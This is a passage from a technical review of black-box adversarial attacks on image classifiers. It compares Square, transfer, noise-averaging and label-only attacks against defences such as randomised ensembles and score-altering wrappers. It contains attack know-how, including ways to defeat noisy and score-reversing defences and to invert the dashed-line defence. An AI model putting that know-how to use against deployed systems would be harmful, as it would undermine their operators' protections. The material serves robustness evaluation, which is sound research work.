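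Robust surrogates make attacks less successful against an ordinary target. On the undefended ResNet-50, they reduced BASES's success rate from 81.08% to 17.94%, and success fell by an average of 35.19 points across the attacks. Against robust targets, they raised success by an average of 6.42 points. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained may have to try both kinds of surrogate.

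### An ensemble that AutoAttack ranks too high

The choice of surrogate can also reverse the ranking of defences. Bai and colleagues combined an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one, which keeps accuracy high on unaltered images. Their ensemble has 58.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and ranks second on the leaderboard *RobustBlack* used, while the robust ResNet-18 has 25.32% and ranks 21st.

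With ordinary surrogates, however, BASES succeeded on 4.77% of images against the ensemble and 2.36% against ResNet-18. MI-FGSM succeeded on 2.03% and 1.28%, respectively. The study lists seven attacks, not including Square, against which the ensemble did worse than models with standard adversarial training. All seven use surrogates. They are MI-FGSM, DI-FGSM, two variance-reducing relatives of MI-FGSM, SGM, Ghost Networks and BASES.

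The proposed explanation is that examples computed on ordinary surrogates also fool the ensemble's ordinary member. The results with robust surrogates, which do not resemble that member, fit this explanation well, because the ensemble was no longer at a disadvantage. MI-FGSM succeeded on 7.59% of images against the ensemble, compared with 8.94% against Swin-L and 12.44% against ResNet-18. BASES was also less successful against the ensemble than against the other robust targets.

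The ensemble still resisted most of these attacks. But someone choosing a defence by its AutoAttack rank would have expected the ensemble to do better than ResNet-18, and it did worse against an attacker with ordinary surrogates. A test that doesn't use surrogates can't detect that one member of a defence resembles the models an attacker is likely to have.

### Comparing attacks with unequal access and budgets

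The attacks in these comparisons use different resources, which complicates any claim that one is stronger. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) classifies black-box attackers by the queries and scores available to them, how much data they have, and how closely that data matches the target's training data. Transfer attacks usually need such data to train a surrogate, whereas Square needs none.

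An attack can seem more efficient than Square because it has access to surrogate models. In one test by Suya and colleagues, plain Square succeeded on every image with an average of 2,317 queries, while ODS-RGF, a newer attack that uses surrogates, needed 1,242 and succeeded on 97.7%. When they gave Square surrogates as well, it again succeeded on every image and needed 117 queries.

Robustness to plain Square therefore doesn't establish robustness to Square with surrogates. If surrogates cut a search from 20,000 queries to 1,000, an image could withstand AutoAttack's 5,000-query run and still be broken by the hybrid attack. The number of queries saved on a robust target would depend on the surrogate, as it does for BASES.

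Zheng and colleagues found the same advantage for surrogates in a broader comparison of score-based attacks. Their main results are for attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images, an l-infinity limit of 0.03 and, for untargeted attacks, up to 10,000 queries. Square was the best of the random-search attacks, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate gradients. MCG and PRGF, which add information from surrogates, did better than both. The attacks differed mostly in how many queries they needed, since almost all of them eventually reached a high success rate.

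Suya and colleagues consider untargeted attacks on ordinary models mostly solved and recommend testing on robust ones. They also criticize stopping every transfer attack after the same small number of steps, because some methods keep improving after that. They recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off and comparing the total computing time.

*RobustBlack* partly answers this objection by repeating its transfer attacks, which normally take ten steps, with 50 steps at ε = 16/255. Zheng and colleagues found that most transfer attacks level off at about 50 steps. On the robust ResNet-50, the longer runs raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 10.52% to 12.67% and that of LGV from 15.16% to 16.39%. The low step count therefore explains little of these attacks' weakness. Changing the surrogate had a far greater effect, even at the smaller limit of 4/255.

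Some evidence suggests that the same images are hard for different attacks. On the undefended ResNet-50, Zheng and colleagues found images on which every query-based attack failed or needed a very large number of queries. These images lay far from the model's decision boundary, so any attack had to change them more. If this also holds for adversarially trained models, surviving Square would suggest that an image is hard to attack in general. But an image can also survive because Square searched in the wrong directions, and a success rate doesn't distinguish the two cases.

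To separate them, a study would have to run Square for its full 5,000 queries on robust models, then run the other attacks on the inputs Square failed to break, using robust surrogate models for any attack that needs a surrogate.

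## What happens when the model masks its gradients or answers at random?

Adversarial training hinders attacks mainly by reducing the number of adversarial examples. Other defences leave the adversarial examples in place but corrupt the information that attacks use to find them. Masked gradients mislead attacks that follow the slope of the loss, and random answers mislead attacks such as Square that compare the model's answers to different queries. A model that combines the two can withstand almost all of AutoAttack and still have adversarial examples for most images.

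### A small network in front of a frozen classifier

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built such models by freezing the weights of a trained classifier, the backbone, and placing DnCNN in front of it. DnCNN is a small convolutional network designed to remove noise from images. A skip connection carries the image past DnCNN's layers, so the layers only compute a correction to it. They then used adversarial training on this front end alone, for at most one pass through the training images and with a learning rate of around one millionth. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally takes dozens of passes.

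After so little training, the front end hardly changes a picture, and the combined model keeps the backbone's accuracy on unaltered images. Most adversarial examples that fool the backbone should also fool the combined model, because the backbone receives nearly the same altered picture as before. Yet on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and a normally trained ResNet-18 as the backbone, PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered the combined model's accuracy only from 91% to 88%. When Boytsov and colleagues computed each gradient from the backbone alone, PGD with ten steps and five restarts reduced accuracy to zero.

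The gradients show little sign of masking, since they don't vanish as they do in the model by Atzmon and colleagues. No entry was infinite or undefined, and only 10 to 30% were very small, much as in the model without a front end. The main difference was that the extreme values were one or two orders of magnitude larger with the front end. The front end has no component that obviously breaks gradients, such as JPEG compression, and skip connections normally help gradients pass through a network.

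At ε = 1, an attacker can change every pixel to any value, so they can replace a photograph of a frog with one of a truck, and the true robust accuracy is zero. The front-end models still classified some images correctly under attack, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples.

On the ResNet-18 model, the gradient attacks in AutoAttack left 75% accuracy, while Square left 1%, the same as it left on the backbone alone. The front end barely changes the scores, so Square can still use them to compare images.

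Square was less effective when the backbone was adversarially trained. With a backbone trained at ε = 2/255 and attacks at 8/255, the combined model's accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images was 95.2% without an attack and 92.4% after the gradient attacks. Square reduced it to 41.0%. Boytsov and colleagues also ran APGD on the backbone alone and submitted the resulting images to the combined model, which classified 15.2% of them correctly. If both tests used the same 500 images, the combined model classified at least 129 of them correctly under the full AutoAttack but not under this transfer attack.

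The transfer attack requires the backbone's weights, and the attacker has to know, or guess, that the front end can be ignored. Someone who can only send queries has neither advantage and would probably do less well with a separately trained surrogate. The 15.2% figure therefore shows how many adversarial examples Square missed, but not that an ordinary black-box attacker would find them. The attack would be much easier if the developer put the front end on a publicly available backbone.

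### Three models, one chosen at random

Boytsov and colleagues next trained three such models and used them in what they call a randomised ensemble, which picks one model at random for each query. An ordinary ensemble instead combines its members' answers and gives the same scores each time. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each system classified correctly at ε = 8/255, with normally trained ResNet-18 backbones.

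| System | No attack | PGD | Square | PGD with the backbone's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91 | 0 | 1 | – |
| One network with a front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three networks | 92 | 2 | 76 | – |
| Random choice of three, with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stops PGD but not Square, random choice stops Square but not PGD, and the two together stop both attacks. The adversarial examples still exist, since PGD with the backbone's gradients succeeds on nearly every image in the last row.

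In the third row, PGD succeeds without accounting for the randomness. Boytsov and colleagues attribute this to the three networks' shared architecture, which lets PGD find changes that fool all of them. When they combined three different architectures, each adversarially trained at 2/255, PGD left 64% accuracy, even though the members averaged 30% when attacked separately. AutoAttack, with its gradients averaged over repeated runs, left 29%, so randomness alone didn't defeat it.

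Combining randomness with masked gradients did defeat it. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results for adversarially trained backbones, again with attacks at 8/255.

| Training ε of the backbone | System | No attack | After gradient attacks | After adding Square | Transfer from the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | One model | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 ± 4.3 | 15.2 ± 3.2 |
| 2/255 | Random choice of three | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 ± 2.5 | 18.2 ± 3.6 |
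| 4/255 | One model | 92.2 | 90.6 | 56.4 ± 4.4 | 32.6 ± 4.1 |
| 4/255 | Random choice of three | 92.2 | 90.6 | 89.0 ± 2.8 | 35.6 ± 4.3 |
| 8/255 | One model | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 ± 4.3 | 43.6 ± 4.4 |
| 8/255 | Random choice of three | 84.8 | 82.2 | 80.2 ± 3.5 | 45.2 ± 4.4 |

(Boytsov and colleagues describe these as 99% confidence intervals, but for 500 images their widths fit 95% intervals. True 99% intervals would be about a third wider, which is still far too narrow to bridge the gaps discussed here.)

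With backbones trained at 2/255, Square lowered the accuracy of the single model by 51.4 points and that of the random ensemble by only 1.6. The transfer attack left almost the same accuracy on both. At 90.8%, the ensemble would have been far ahead of the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the time, which had 71.1%. (RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models.)

The transfer attack also reverses AutoAttack's ranking of the three ensembles. Under AutoAttack, the ensemble with backbones trained at 2/255 looks the most robust and the one trained at 8/255 the least. Under the transfer attack, the 2/255 ensemble is the least robust at 18.2%, the 8/255 ensemble is the most robust at 45.2%, and the third is in between at 35.6%.

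Randomized ensembles have looked more robust than they were. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes an adaptive attack that broke ensembles that common PGD-based attacks had failed to break. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* reports that ensembles built with existing methods are more vulnerable than their developers claimed.

A model's outputs can also be random by accident. In PyTorch, a common software library, a developer may forget to switch the model out of training mode before testing it. If the model uses dropout, which disables randomly chosen parts of the network during training, dropout stays on during the test, and the scores for the same input vary from query to query.

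### Why noise misleads Square

Suppose the current image has a margin loss of 0.6 and a proposed square would lower it to 0.5. The model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every reading of the loss. If an attack compares one reading of each image, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of about 0.28, nearly three times the real improvement. The attack would then reject the better image 36% of the time, and it would accept a square that raises the loss by 0.1 equally often.

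Square is more vulnerable to noise than this comparison suggests because it accepts a proposal only if its loss reading is below the lowest so far. Suppose 100 proposals in a row leave the true loss at 0.6. The lowest of their readings will be around 0.1 by luck. The good square, whose true loss is 0.5, then has about a 2% chance of a reading below 0.1.

An attacker can reduce the noise by sending each image several times and averaging the answers. Averaging ten answers cuts the standard deviation from 0.2 to about 0.063. The same 100 queries then cover only ten proposals, and the lowest of their averages will be around 0.5, so the good square has about an even chance of being accepted. Testing it takes ten queries, but using those queries to try ten equally good squares once each, without averaging, would give only about a one-in-five chance that any of them was accepted.

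Noise also causes a problem at the end of the search, because Square normally stops at the first negative margin loss. In a random ensemble, that loss may come from the only member the image fools. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the AutoAttack code, that AutoAttack uses a single evaluation to decide whether an image is adversarial. If an image fools one of three equally likely models, the system classifies it correctly two times out of three, but a single evaluation still has a one-in-three chance of counting it as broken.

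### The order of black-box attacks changes

Boytsov and colleagues also ran PGD as a black-box attack, estimating its gradients from score differences. This attack is weaker than Square on an undefended model but stronger on many of the random ensembles. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, with 99% confidence intervals. ImageNet results use ε = 4/255 and 200 images, and CIFAR-100 results use ε = 8/255 and 500 images.

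| Target | Square | Estimated-gradient PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet transformer | 18 ± 8 | 60 ± 9 |
| One CIFAR-100 transformer | 2 ± 2 | 8 ± 3 |
| Random choice of three CIFAR-100 transformers | 64 ± 6 | 46 ± 5 |

The intervals in each row don't overlap, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the reversal. The first and last rows differ in dataset as well as in randomness, so the middle row is needed for a comparison on the same dataset. On CIFAR-100 alone, Square goes from 6 points ahead to 18 points behind. The gap was larger on a random ensemble of wide residual networks for CIFAR-10, with 77% accuracy under Square and 45% under the attack using estimated gradients.

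The attacks also used different numbers of queries. Square could use up to 5,000, while the estimated-gradient attack took ten steps, each testing pixels in random groups of five with two queries per group. For a CIFAR image of 1,024 pixels, this comes to about 4,100 queries if each test changes all three colours together, or 12,300 if it changes them separately. On ImageNet, the attack first merged pixels into 8 by 8 squares, which gives about 3,100 or 9,400 queries. More queries may have helped the estimated-gradient attack against the CIFAR-100 ensemble, but it had the same settings against the single CIFAR-100 transformer, where Square was stronger.

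A rough calculation suggests why gradient estimation is less affected when each query goes to one of three models at random. Two consecutive queries reach the same model a third of the time, and the difference between their scores then has the right sign. Otherwise, the difference mostly reflects the two models' disagreement, so its sign is right only about half the time. The attack therefore moves about two thirds of the pixel groups in the right direction at each step. It also takes new measurements at every step, so one lucky reading can't stall the rest of the search.

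The reversal doesn't always occur. On a random ensemble of ImageNet transformers with front ends, accuracy was 69% under Square and 68% under the estimated-gradient attack. On ImageNet transformers without front ends, choosing a model at random hardly affected either attack, and accuracy under Square was 18% for both the single model and the ensemble. Perhaps the three members were identical or nearly identical copies of one pretrained network, in which case choosing among them would add little noise.

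### AutoAttack's version for random models

AutoAttack has a version for randomised defences, called "rand". It runs only APGD, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and leaves out FAB and Square. If someone runs the standard version on a model with random outputs, the software prints a warning that suggests "rand" instead. Boytsov and colleagues call this warning easy to miss. They added Square to "rand" for their tests of ensembles. A good result from the unmodified "rand" is therefore no evidence of robustness to Square, let alone to other black-box attacks.

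Croce and Hein's original tests of randomised defences included Square for some models. Against an ensemble of five residual networks, they changed Square to accept a square only if the loss fell on average over 20 runs of the model, and limited it to 1,000 steps. This version reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 82.39% to 78.61%, while APGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 48.81%. Square performed poorly even though it evaluated the model up to 20,000 times per image, four times as many as in a standard run.

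The gap was wider on JEM, a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues that can also generate images. JEM-10 refines each picture in ten partly random steps before classifying it. At ε = 8/255, it had 79.32% accuracy under Square and 9.92% under the combined attacks.

However, Croce and Hein didn't run this Square search on JEM-10. They attacked JEM-0, which skips the refinement, and reused the resulting images on JEM-10. JEM-0's accuracy was 73.12% under Square and 6.36% under the combined attacks, so reusing the images explains only a small part of the gap. Randomness may not explain much of it either, since Croce and Hein considered JEM-0's random component to have little influence and so attacked it without averaging. JEM therefore shows that a model can resist Square and still be easy to attack with gradients, but it is weaker evidence that noise is the cause.

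### Noise on inputs and hidden features

Some developers add noise to defend against attackers who can only send queries. They may add it to the image or to the hidden features, which are the numbers a network passes from one layer to the next. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) compares both methods under five black-box attacks. It uses noise levels that lower accuracy on unaltered images by only a few points, since a developer would rarely accept a larger drop.

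They also analysed how often noise makes a random search take the wrong decision. Let μ be the variance of the attacker's proposed changes and ν the variance of the noise on the features. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the loss as linear near the image and show that the probability of a wrong decision rises with

r = √(2ν/μ) · ‖gradient at the features‖ / ‖gradient at the image‖.

Under the same approximation, the probability is arctan(r)/π. It is 25% when r is 1 and about 40% when r is 3, and it approaches 50%, no better than guessing, as r grows. The result assumes normally distributed proposals, which Square doesn't use, and ignores the fact that Square keeps the lowest reading. In tests on VGG19, a convolutional network, r was larger after a step towards an adversarial example, so the noise may hinder a search more as it gets closer to success.

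The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images after 10,000 queries. The noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 2%.

| Model | Noise | Square | SignHunter | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 | On inputs | 48.8 | 26.0 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-50 | On features | 52.8 | 30.6 | 86.2 |
| VGG19 | None | 0.1 | 0.3 | 16.6 |
| VGG19 | On inputs | 27.1 | 21.8 | 58.0 |
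| VGG19 | On features | 58.4 | 42.4 | 77.9 |
| ViT | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.6 |
| ViT | On inputs | 61.2 | 33.3 | 87.0 |
| ViT | On features | 62.7 | 40.7 | 85.6 |

Without noise, Square and SignHunter both break nearly every image, so they look interchangeable on undefended models. When noise is added, SignHunter is stronger in every row. The gap is 27.9 percentage points on the ViT with noisy inputs, so at least 27.9% of the images survived Square but not SignHunter.

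The ranking of NES, Square and SignHunter depends on the model. NES is the weakest of the three on CIFAR-10 but sometimes the strongest on ImageNet. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with feature noise that lowered clean accuracy by about 1%, accuracy fell to 16.8% under NES, 36.0% under Square and 43.4% under SignHunter. With slightly more noise, NES lost most of its advantage, and accuracy was 40.6% under NES and 41.5% under Square.

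Extra queries also help some attacks more than others. On the same ImageNet model with the lower noise level, going from 1,000 to 10,000 queries cut accuracy from 56.7% to 16.8% under NES, but only from 46.3% to 43.4% under SignHunter. Square also gained little on VGG19 with noisy features, where accuracy fell from about 61% to 58.4%. NES combines many readings into each gradient estimate, so the errors partly cancel. An attack that repeatedly compares single readings can stall, and ten times as many queries may not help it much.

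### What attackers who see only labels can do

Nguyen and colleagues also tested two decision-based attacks on the noisy CIFAR-10 models. One of them, SignFlip, starts with a large change to the image that fools the model, then repeatedly shrinks the change and flips the sign of randomly chosen entries. Noise made most of these attacks fail. On ResNet-50, accuracy under SignFlip rose from 20.5% without noise to 85.5% with noisy inputs and 82.5% with noisy features. On VGG19, it rose from 6.4% to 86.0% and 76.5%, respectively.

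RayS was far more successful. Nguyen and colleagues report that it was more effective than the score-based attacks, even on defended models, although it sees only labels. Because an attack with less information did better, this is direct evidence against inferring robustness to other black-box attacks from a good Square result. SignFlip's results show that working without scores doesn't by itself make an attack resistant to noise, so the way RayS searches must also matter.

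An attacker with a copy of the network could do even better. Nguyen and colleagues assume that small noise leaves the model's average scores unchanged, and count an image as adversarial if those averages favour a wrong class. Under that assumption, every adversarial example for the noise-free network is also adversarial for the noisy one. Square broke nearly every image on the noise-free models, so the true robust accuracy of their noisy versions is close to zero.

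The same reasoning applies to one of the highest accuracies in the study. An adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 32.5% accuracy after 1,000 queries of Square, and adding feature noise raised this to 77.8%. If the noise left the average scores unchanged, the adversarial images that Square found without it remained adversarial with it, so the true robust accuracy was at most 32.5%. Noise can still be useful against an attacker who has only query access, but the higher accuracy gives no assurance against one who has the weights or a good surrogate.

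### What averaging recovers, and what it costs

Nguyen and colleagues then let the attacker average five or ten answers for each image. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, as percentages of images classified correctly. The query counts include the repeated queries.

| Attack | Noise | No averaging, 1,000 queries | Average of 5, 1,000 queries | Average of 5, 5,000 queries | Average of 10, 1,000 queries | Average of 10, 10,000 queries |
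|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Inputs | 52.9 | 42.0 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 13.3 |
| Square | Features | 54.5 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 37.3 | 21.1 |
| SignHunter | Inputs | 29.9 | 17.6 | 13.5 | 21.1 | 9.4 |
| SignHunter | Features | 35.1 | 17.3 | 16.4 | 21.5 | 11.3 |
| NES | Inputs | 92.4 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 93.9 | 90.7 |
| NES | Features | 91.8 | 93.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 90.4 |

Averaging helps Square even with a fixed total of 1,000 queries, which lets the search test only a tenth as many squares. The benefit is larger with 10,000 queries. On this model with noisy inputs, Square left 48.8% accuracy without averaging and 13.3% when it averaged ten answers per image, even though the noise in the averaging test was, if anything, slightly stronger. An evaluator who used ordinary Square would have overestimated robustness to the averaged version by about 35 points.

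Averaging more repeated answers doesn't always help an attack. With 1,000 queries, SignHunter did best when it averaged five answers. NES did slightly worse with averaging at the same budget, because it already combines many answers and repeating queries leaves it fewer steps.

Larger squares can also help the attack, because they change the loss more, which makes their effect easier to detect through the noise. On the ViT with noisy inputs, starting with squares that covered 30% of the image instead of 5% reduced accuracy after 1,000 queries from 63.0% to 47.1%. But starting at 10% was less effective than starting at 5%.

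Boytsov and colleagues describe averaging only for the gradient attacks on their ensembles, so Square with averaging might well lower the 90.8% figure. But if Square averaged ten answers per proposal, its 5,000 queries in AutoAttack would cover only 500 proposals, and 500 were far too few even against the noise-free model by Wong and colleagues. A fair test of a noisy model may therefore take 50,000 queries per image, which is practical for a developer who has the model but much less so for an outsider who has to pay for each query.

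## What happens when the model's scores are altered but its decisions are not?

Suppose a developer wraps an image classifier in a few lines of code that return 1 for the class with the highest score and 0 for all the others. Every image still gets the same label, so the model's accuracy and adversarial examples don't change. But the margin loss, which Square tries to lower, is now 1 whenever the model is right and −1 whenever it is wrong.

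In the earlier 4 by 4 example, Square fooled a made-up classifier on its fourth query. The table shows what happens to the same four proposals when the wrapper is in place.

| Query | Proposed change | True margin loss | Loss that Square sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes over the whole image | 0.6 | 1 | Starting point |
| 2 | Top-left square to −8 | 0.2 | 1 | Discarded |
| 3 | Bottom-right square to −8 | 1.0 | 1 | Discarded |
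| 4 | Bottom-left square to +8 | 0.2 | 1 | Discarded |

The second query brings the image much closer to an error, but the loss is 1 before and after, so Square discards the change. The bottom-left square, which completed the attack last time, is now added to the stripes alone and gets only as far as 0.2. Square can still succeed if the stripes, or the stripes plus a single square, are enough to change the label, but it can no longer build on partial progress.

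A decision-based attack gets the same answer to every query with or without the wrapper, so if it uses the same random numbers, it breaks the same images. A transfer attack also breaks the same images in both cases. If Square and a decision-based attack both break an image on the bare model, but Square needs several successive improvements to do so, the wrapper can make Square fail while the decision-based attack still succeeds. This is another counterexample to the claim that surviving Square always means surviving other black-box attacks, but it does not show how often the inference fails on models that people use.

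The wrapper makes the output flat almost everywhere, so AutoAttack's gradient attacks would fail too if someone ran them through it. An evaluator who has the model would notice the ones and zeros and remove the wrapper. An outsider can't remove it but can switch to an attack that needs only labels.

### How an attack works from labels alone

While the model's label stays correct, a decision-based attacker can't tell a useful change from a useless one. The attack therefore starts from an image that the model already labels differently, such as a photograph of something else, and moves it towards the original. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) introduced a well-known attack of this kind, which repeats three steps.

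The first is a binary search for the decision boundary on the straight line between the two images. Suppose the starting image is at a distance of 8 from the original and the label changes at 2.9. The attack tests the midpoint, at 4, and gets a wrong label, so it moves there. The next midpoint, at 2, gets the right label, so the boundary is between 2 and 4. Three more queries narrow the range to between 2.75 and 3, and the attack keeps the misclassified image at 3.

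Next, the attack estimates which way the boundary faces. It queries many points at small random offsets from the image it has kept, reverses the offsets that give the right label, and then averages all the offsets. The result is roughly perpendicular to the boundary and points into the misclassified region. The attack takes a step in that direction and begins a new binary search towards the original. This search usually meets the boundary at a point closer to the original. The attack succeeds if the distance falls to ε or less.

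These steps take many queries because a label shows only which side of the boundary an image is on. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to models with random outputs, HopSkipJump stops each binary search when the remaining interval is d^(−3/2) times the distance to the original image, where d is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, each search takes about 18 queries. The number of random offsets grows with the square root of the round number. If the first round uses 100, the 25th uses 500, and all 25 rounds take about 9,000 queries.

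An attack that sees scores, by contrast, can measure its progress long before the label changes. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared score-based and decision-based attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18 with unaltered outputs in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, using ε = 0.1 and at most 1,000 queries. Square, which uses scores, reduced accuracy to 0.0% with an average of 14 queries. Of the attacks that use only decisions, RayS reduced it to 4.2% with an average of 260 queries, and HopSkipJump reduced it to 35.6%.

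### A defence that sends Square the wrong way

Users often need to know how confident a model is, so few services would want to return only ones and zeros. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence that adjusts a classifier's raw scores without changing the classifier itself. The adjusted scores mislead attackers who compare them but still give users useful confidence values.

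The defence works on the lead of the highest-scoring class, which equals the margin loss while the model is right. It divides the possible leads into intervals of length 6. If l is the true lead and a is the midpoint of its interval, the linear variant reports

a − (l − a).

Between 0 and 6, where a = 3, this is simply 6 − l. The sine variant instead reports

l − 4.2 · sin(π(1 − (l − a)/3)).

| True lead | Linear variant reports | Sine variant reports |
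|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

Suppose Square's current image has a true lead of 4.5, which the linear variant turns into a loss of 1.5. Square rejects a change that lowers the true lead to 3, because the loss appears to rise, but would accept one that raises the true lead to 5.5. To get past the defense, it needs a single change large enough to move the image across the decision boundary. The sine variant reverses the trend only in the middle of each interval, which avoids the sudden jumps between intervals that could reveal the linear variant.

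Both formulas keep the reported lead positive, so the label should never change. In practice, the defence finds the new scores through 100 steps of numerical optimization, which also tries to bring the reported confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 94.78% to 94.84%, so the label changed for at least six of the 10,000 test images. Chen and colleagues accurately describe the predictions as "hardly changed".

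The next table gives their results on this model, a normally trained WideResNet-28, at ε = 8/255. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly after 100 and 2,500 queries.

| Attack | No defence: 100, 2,500 queries | Linear variant: 100, 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 39.38, 0.09 | 81.36, 80.59 |
| SignHunter | 41.14, 0.04 | 79.41, 76.71 |
| NES | 83.42, 12.24 | 90.62, 85.95 |
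| QueryNet | 13.50, 0.03 | 50.01, 49.63 |

If Square is the only test, the defended model looks more robust than an adversarially trained one, which kept 67.44% accuracy after 2,500 queries. Adding the defence to the adversarially trained model raised its accuracy under Square to 80.13%, while its accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 87.02%. The 12.7-point gain comes from the altered scores, because the decisions are practically the same.

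Even other score-based attacks break more images than Square when the scores are altered. QueryNet trains surrogate models to imitate the target's outputs and uses them to guide its search. Accuracy was 49.63% under QueryNet and 80.59% under Square, so at least 30.96% of the test images survived Square but not QueryNet. SignHunter, which uses no surrogates, also broke at least 3.9% of the images that Square didn't.

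### Would an attack on labels do better?

Chen and colleagues ran one decision-based attack, RamBo, but only on the undefended model. The defence changes so few labels that RamBo should do about as well on the defended model, so these results can serve as an estimate for it. The table gives accuracy after 2,500 queries at several l2 limits.

| l2 limit | RamBo, no defence | Square, no defence | Square, linear variant |
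|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.78 | 18.75 | 92.63 |
| 1.5 | 94.10 | 0.31 | 82.38 |
| 2.0 | 69.50 | 0.02 | 72.99 |
| 2.5 | 10.38 | 0.01 | 63.46 |

At a limit of 2.5, RamBo would probably reduce the defended model's accuracy to about 10%, while Square reduces it to 63%, so more than half the images would survive Square but not RamBo. At the usual limit of 0.5, RamBo succeeds on no images in 2,500 queries, and Square does slightly better despite the altered scores. A decision-based attack therefore exposes this defence only if the attacker may make large changes or send many more queries.

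Chen and colleagues consider decision-based attacks too slow to be much of a threat, and they do not claim that their defence stops such attacks. They also warn that the defence would undesirably raise a model's accuracy under AutoAttack without improving its worst-case robustness.

### Square with a different rule for accepting changes

An attacker who suspects that the scores are reversed can accept changes that raise the loss. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31% under the linear variant but held at 76.41% under the sine variant. They argue that real attackers would need great effort to discover what the defence does.

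*Dashed Line Defense* shows that a small change to Square makes it more effective against altered scores. The reversing version starts by lowering the reported loss as usual. After 23 consecutive proposals without improvement, it accepts only changes that don't lower the loss, then switches back when it next gets stuck. The attacker doesn't have to know where the intervals are. In tests on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries, the reversing version reduced a WideResNet-50's accuracy from 73.4% under ordinary Square to 22.2% for the linear variant, and from 52.4% to 36.8% for the sine variant. With the linear variant, at least 51.2% of the images therefore survived ordinary Square but not the reversing version, which had the same access and query budget.

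The paper's own defence tries to mislead the search in both directions. It again divides the leads into intervals of length 6. Within the lowest interval, it reports one of two values for a true lead l:

upper value = 1.8 + 0.7l

lower value = 1.8 − 0.3l.

Bands of l, each 0.12 wide, alternate between the two formulas. The defence then adjusts only the top score so that its lead matches the reported value. Since that value stays positive, every label stays the same.

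Suppose Square holds an image with a true lead of 2.9, which falls in an upper band, so the reported loss is 3.83. Square accepts a small improvement to 2.8, which falls in a lower band and gives 0.96. It then rejects further improvements to 2.7 and 2.6, because they give 3.69 and 1.02, both higher than 0.96. But it would accept a worse image with a true lead of 4.5, which gives 0.45. Reversing the search doesn't help for long, because in the upper bands a higher reported loss means a higher true lead.

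The paper tests two other versions of Square. One accepts a worse image half the time. The other uses simulated annealing, in which the chance of accepting a worse image depends on how much worse it is and shrinks as the search goes on. The table shows the WideResNet-50's accuracy under all four versions.

| Version of Square | No defence | Sine variant | Linear variant | Dashed-line defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
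| Ordinary | 1.6 | 52.4 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Reversing | 5.9 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| Accepts worse images half the time | 36.4 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

The new defence has the best worst case, at 60.9%, and also does best on the other two networks in the study. But simulated annealing leaves 58.1% accuracy even with no defence, so the 60.9% is due more to the weakness of this attack than to the strength of the defence. The paper calls its worst case a Nash equilibrium, the outcome when attacker and defender both play optimally, but the attacker chose from only four versions of Square.

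A theorem also limits how often ordinary Square can succeed, even with unlimited queries. If the true lead starts at 6 or more, no single proposal changes it by as much as s, and the defence picks the upper value at random with probability p, then Square's probability of success is at most p raised to the power (6 − s)/s, with the exponent rounded down. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.5, that is less than 1 in 2,000. In the experiments, however, ordinary Square broke 27.7% of the images within 2,500 queries. Many of those images probably started with a smaller lead or were broken by one of the large changes that Square makes early on.

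The formulas also allow an attack that none of the four versions uses, in which an attacker who knows the settings undoes the change. In the lowest interval, the upper values all lie between 1.8 and 6 and the lower values between 0 and 1.8, so the attacker can tell which formula produced a reported number. For example, a reported loss of 0.96 must be a lower value, so the true lead is (1.8 − 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8. Higher intervals work the same way. If the service returns its scores precisely enough, the attacker can run ordinary Square on the recovered leads without extra queries, and accuracy should fall to the undefended model's 1.6%.

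### Is Square enough to test such a defence?

*Dashed Line Defense* uses only Square and its modified versions because BlackboxBench ranks Square as the strongest score-based attack. In preliminary tests, Bandits and SignHunter were also too weak to give meaningful results.

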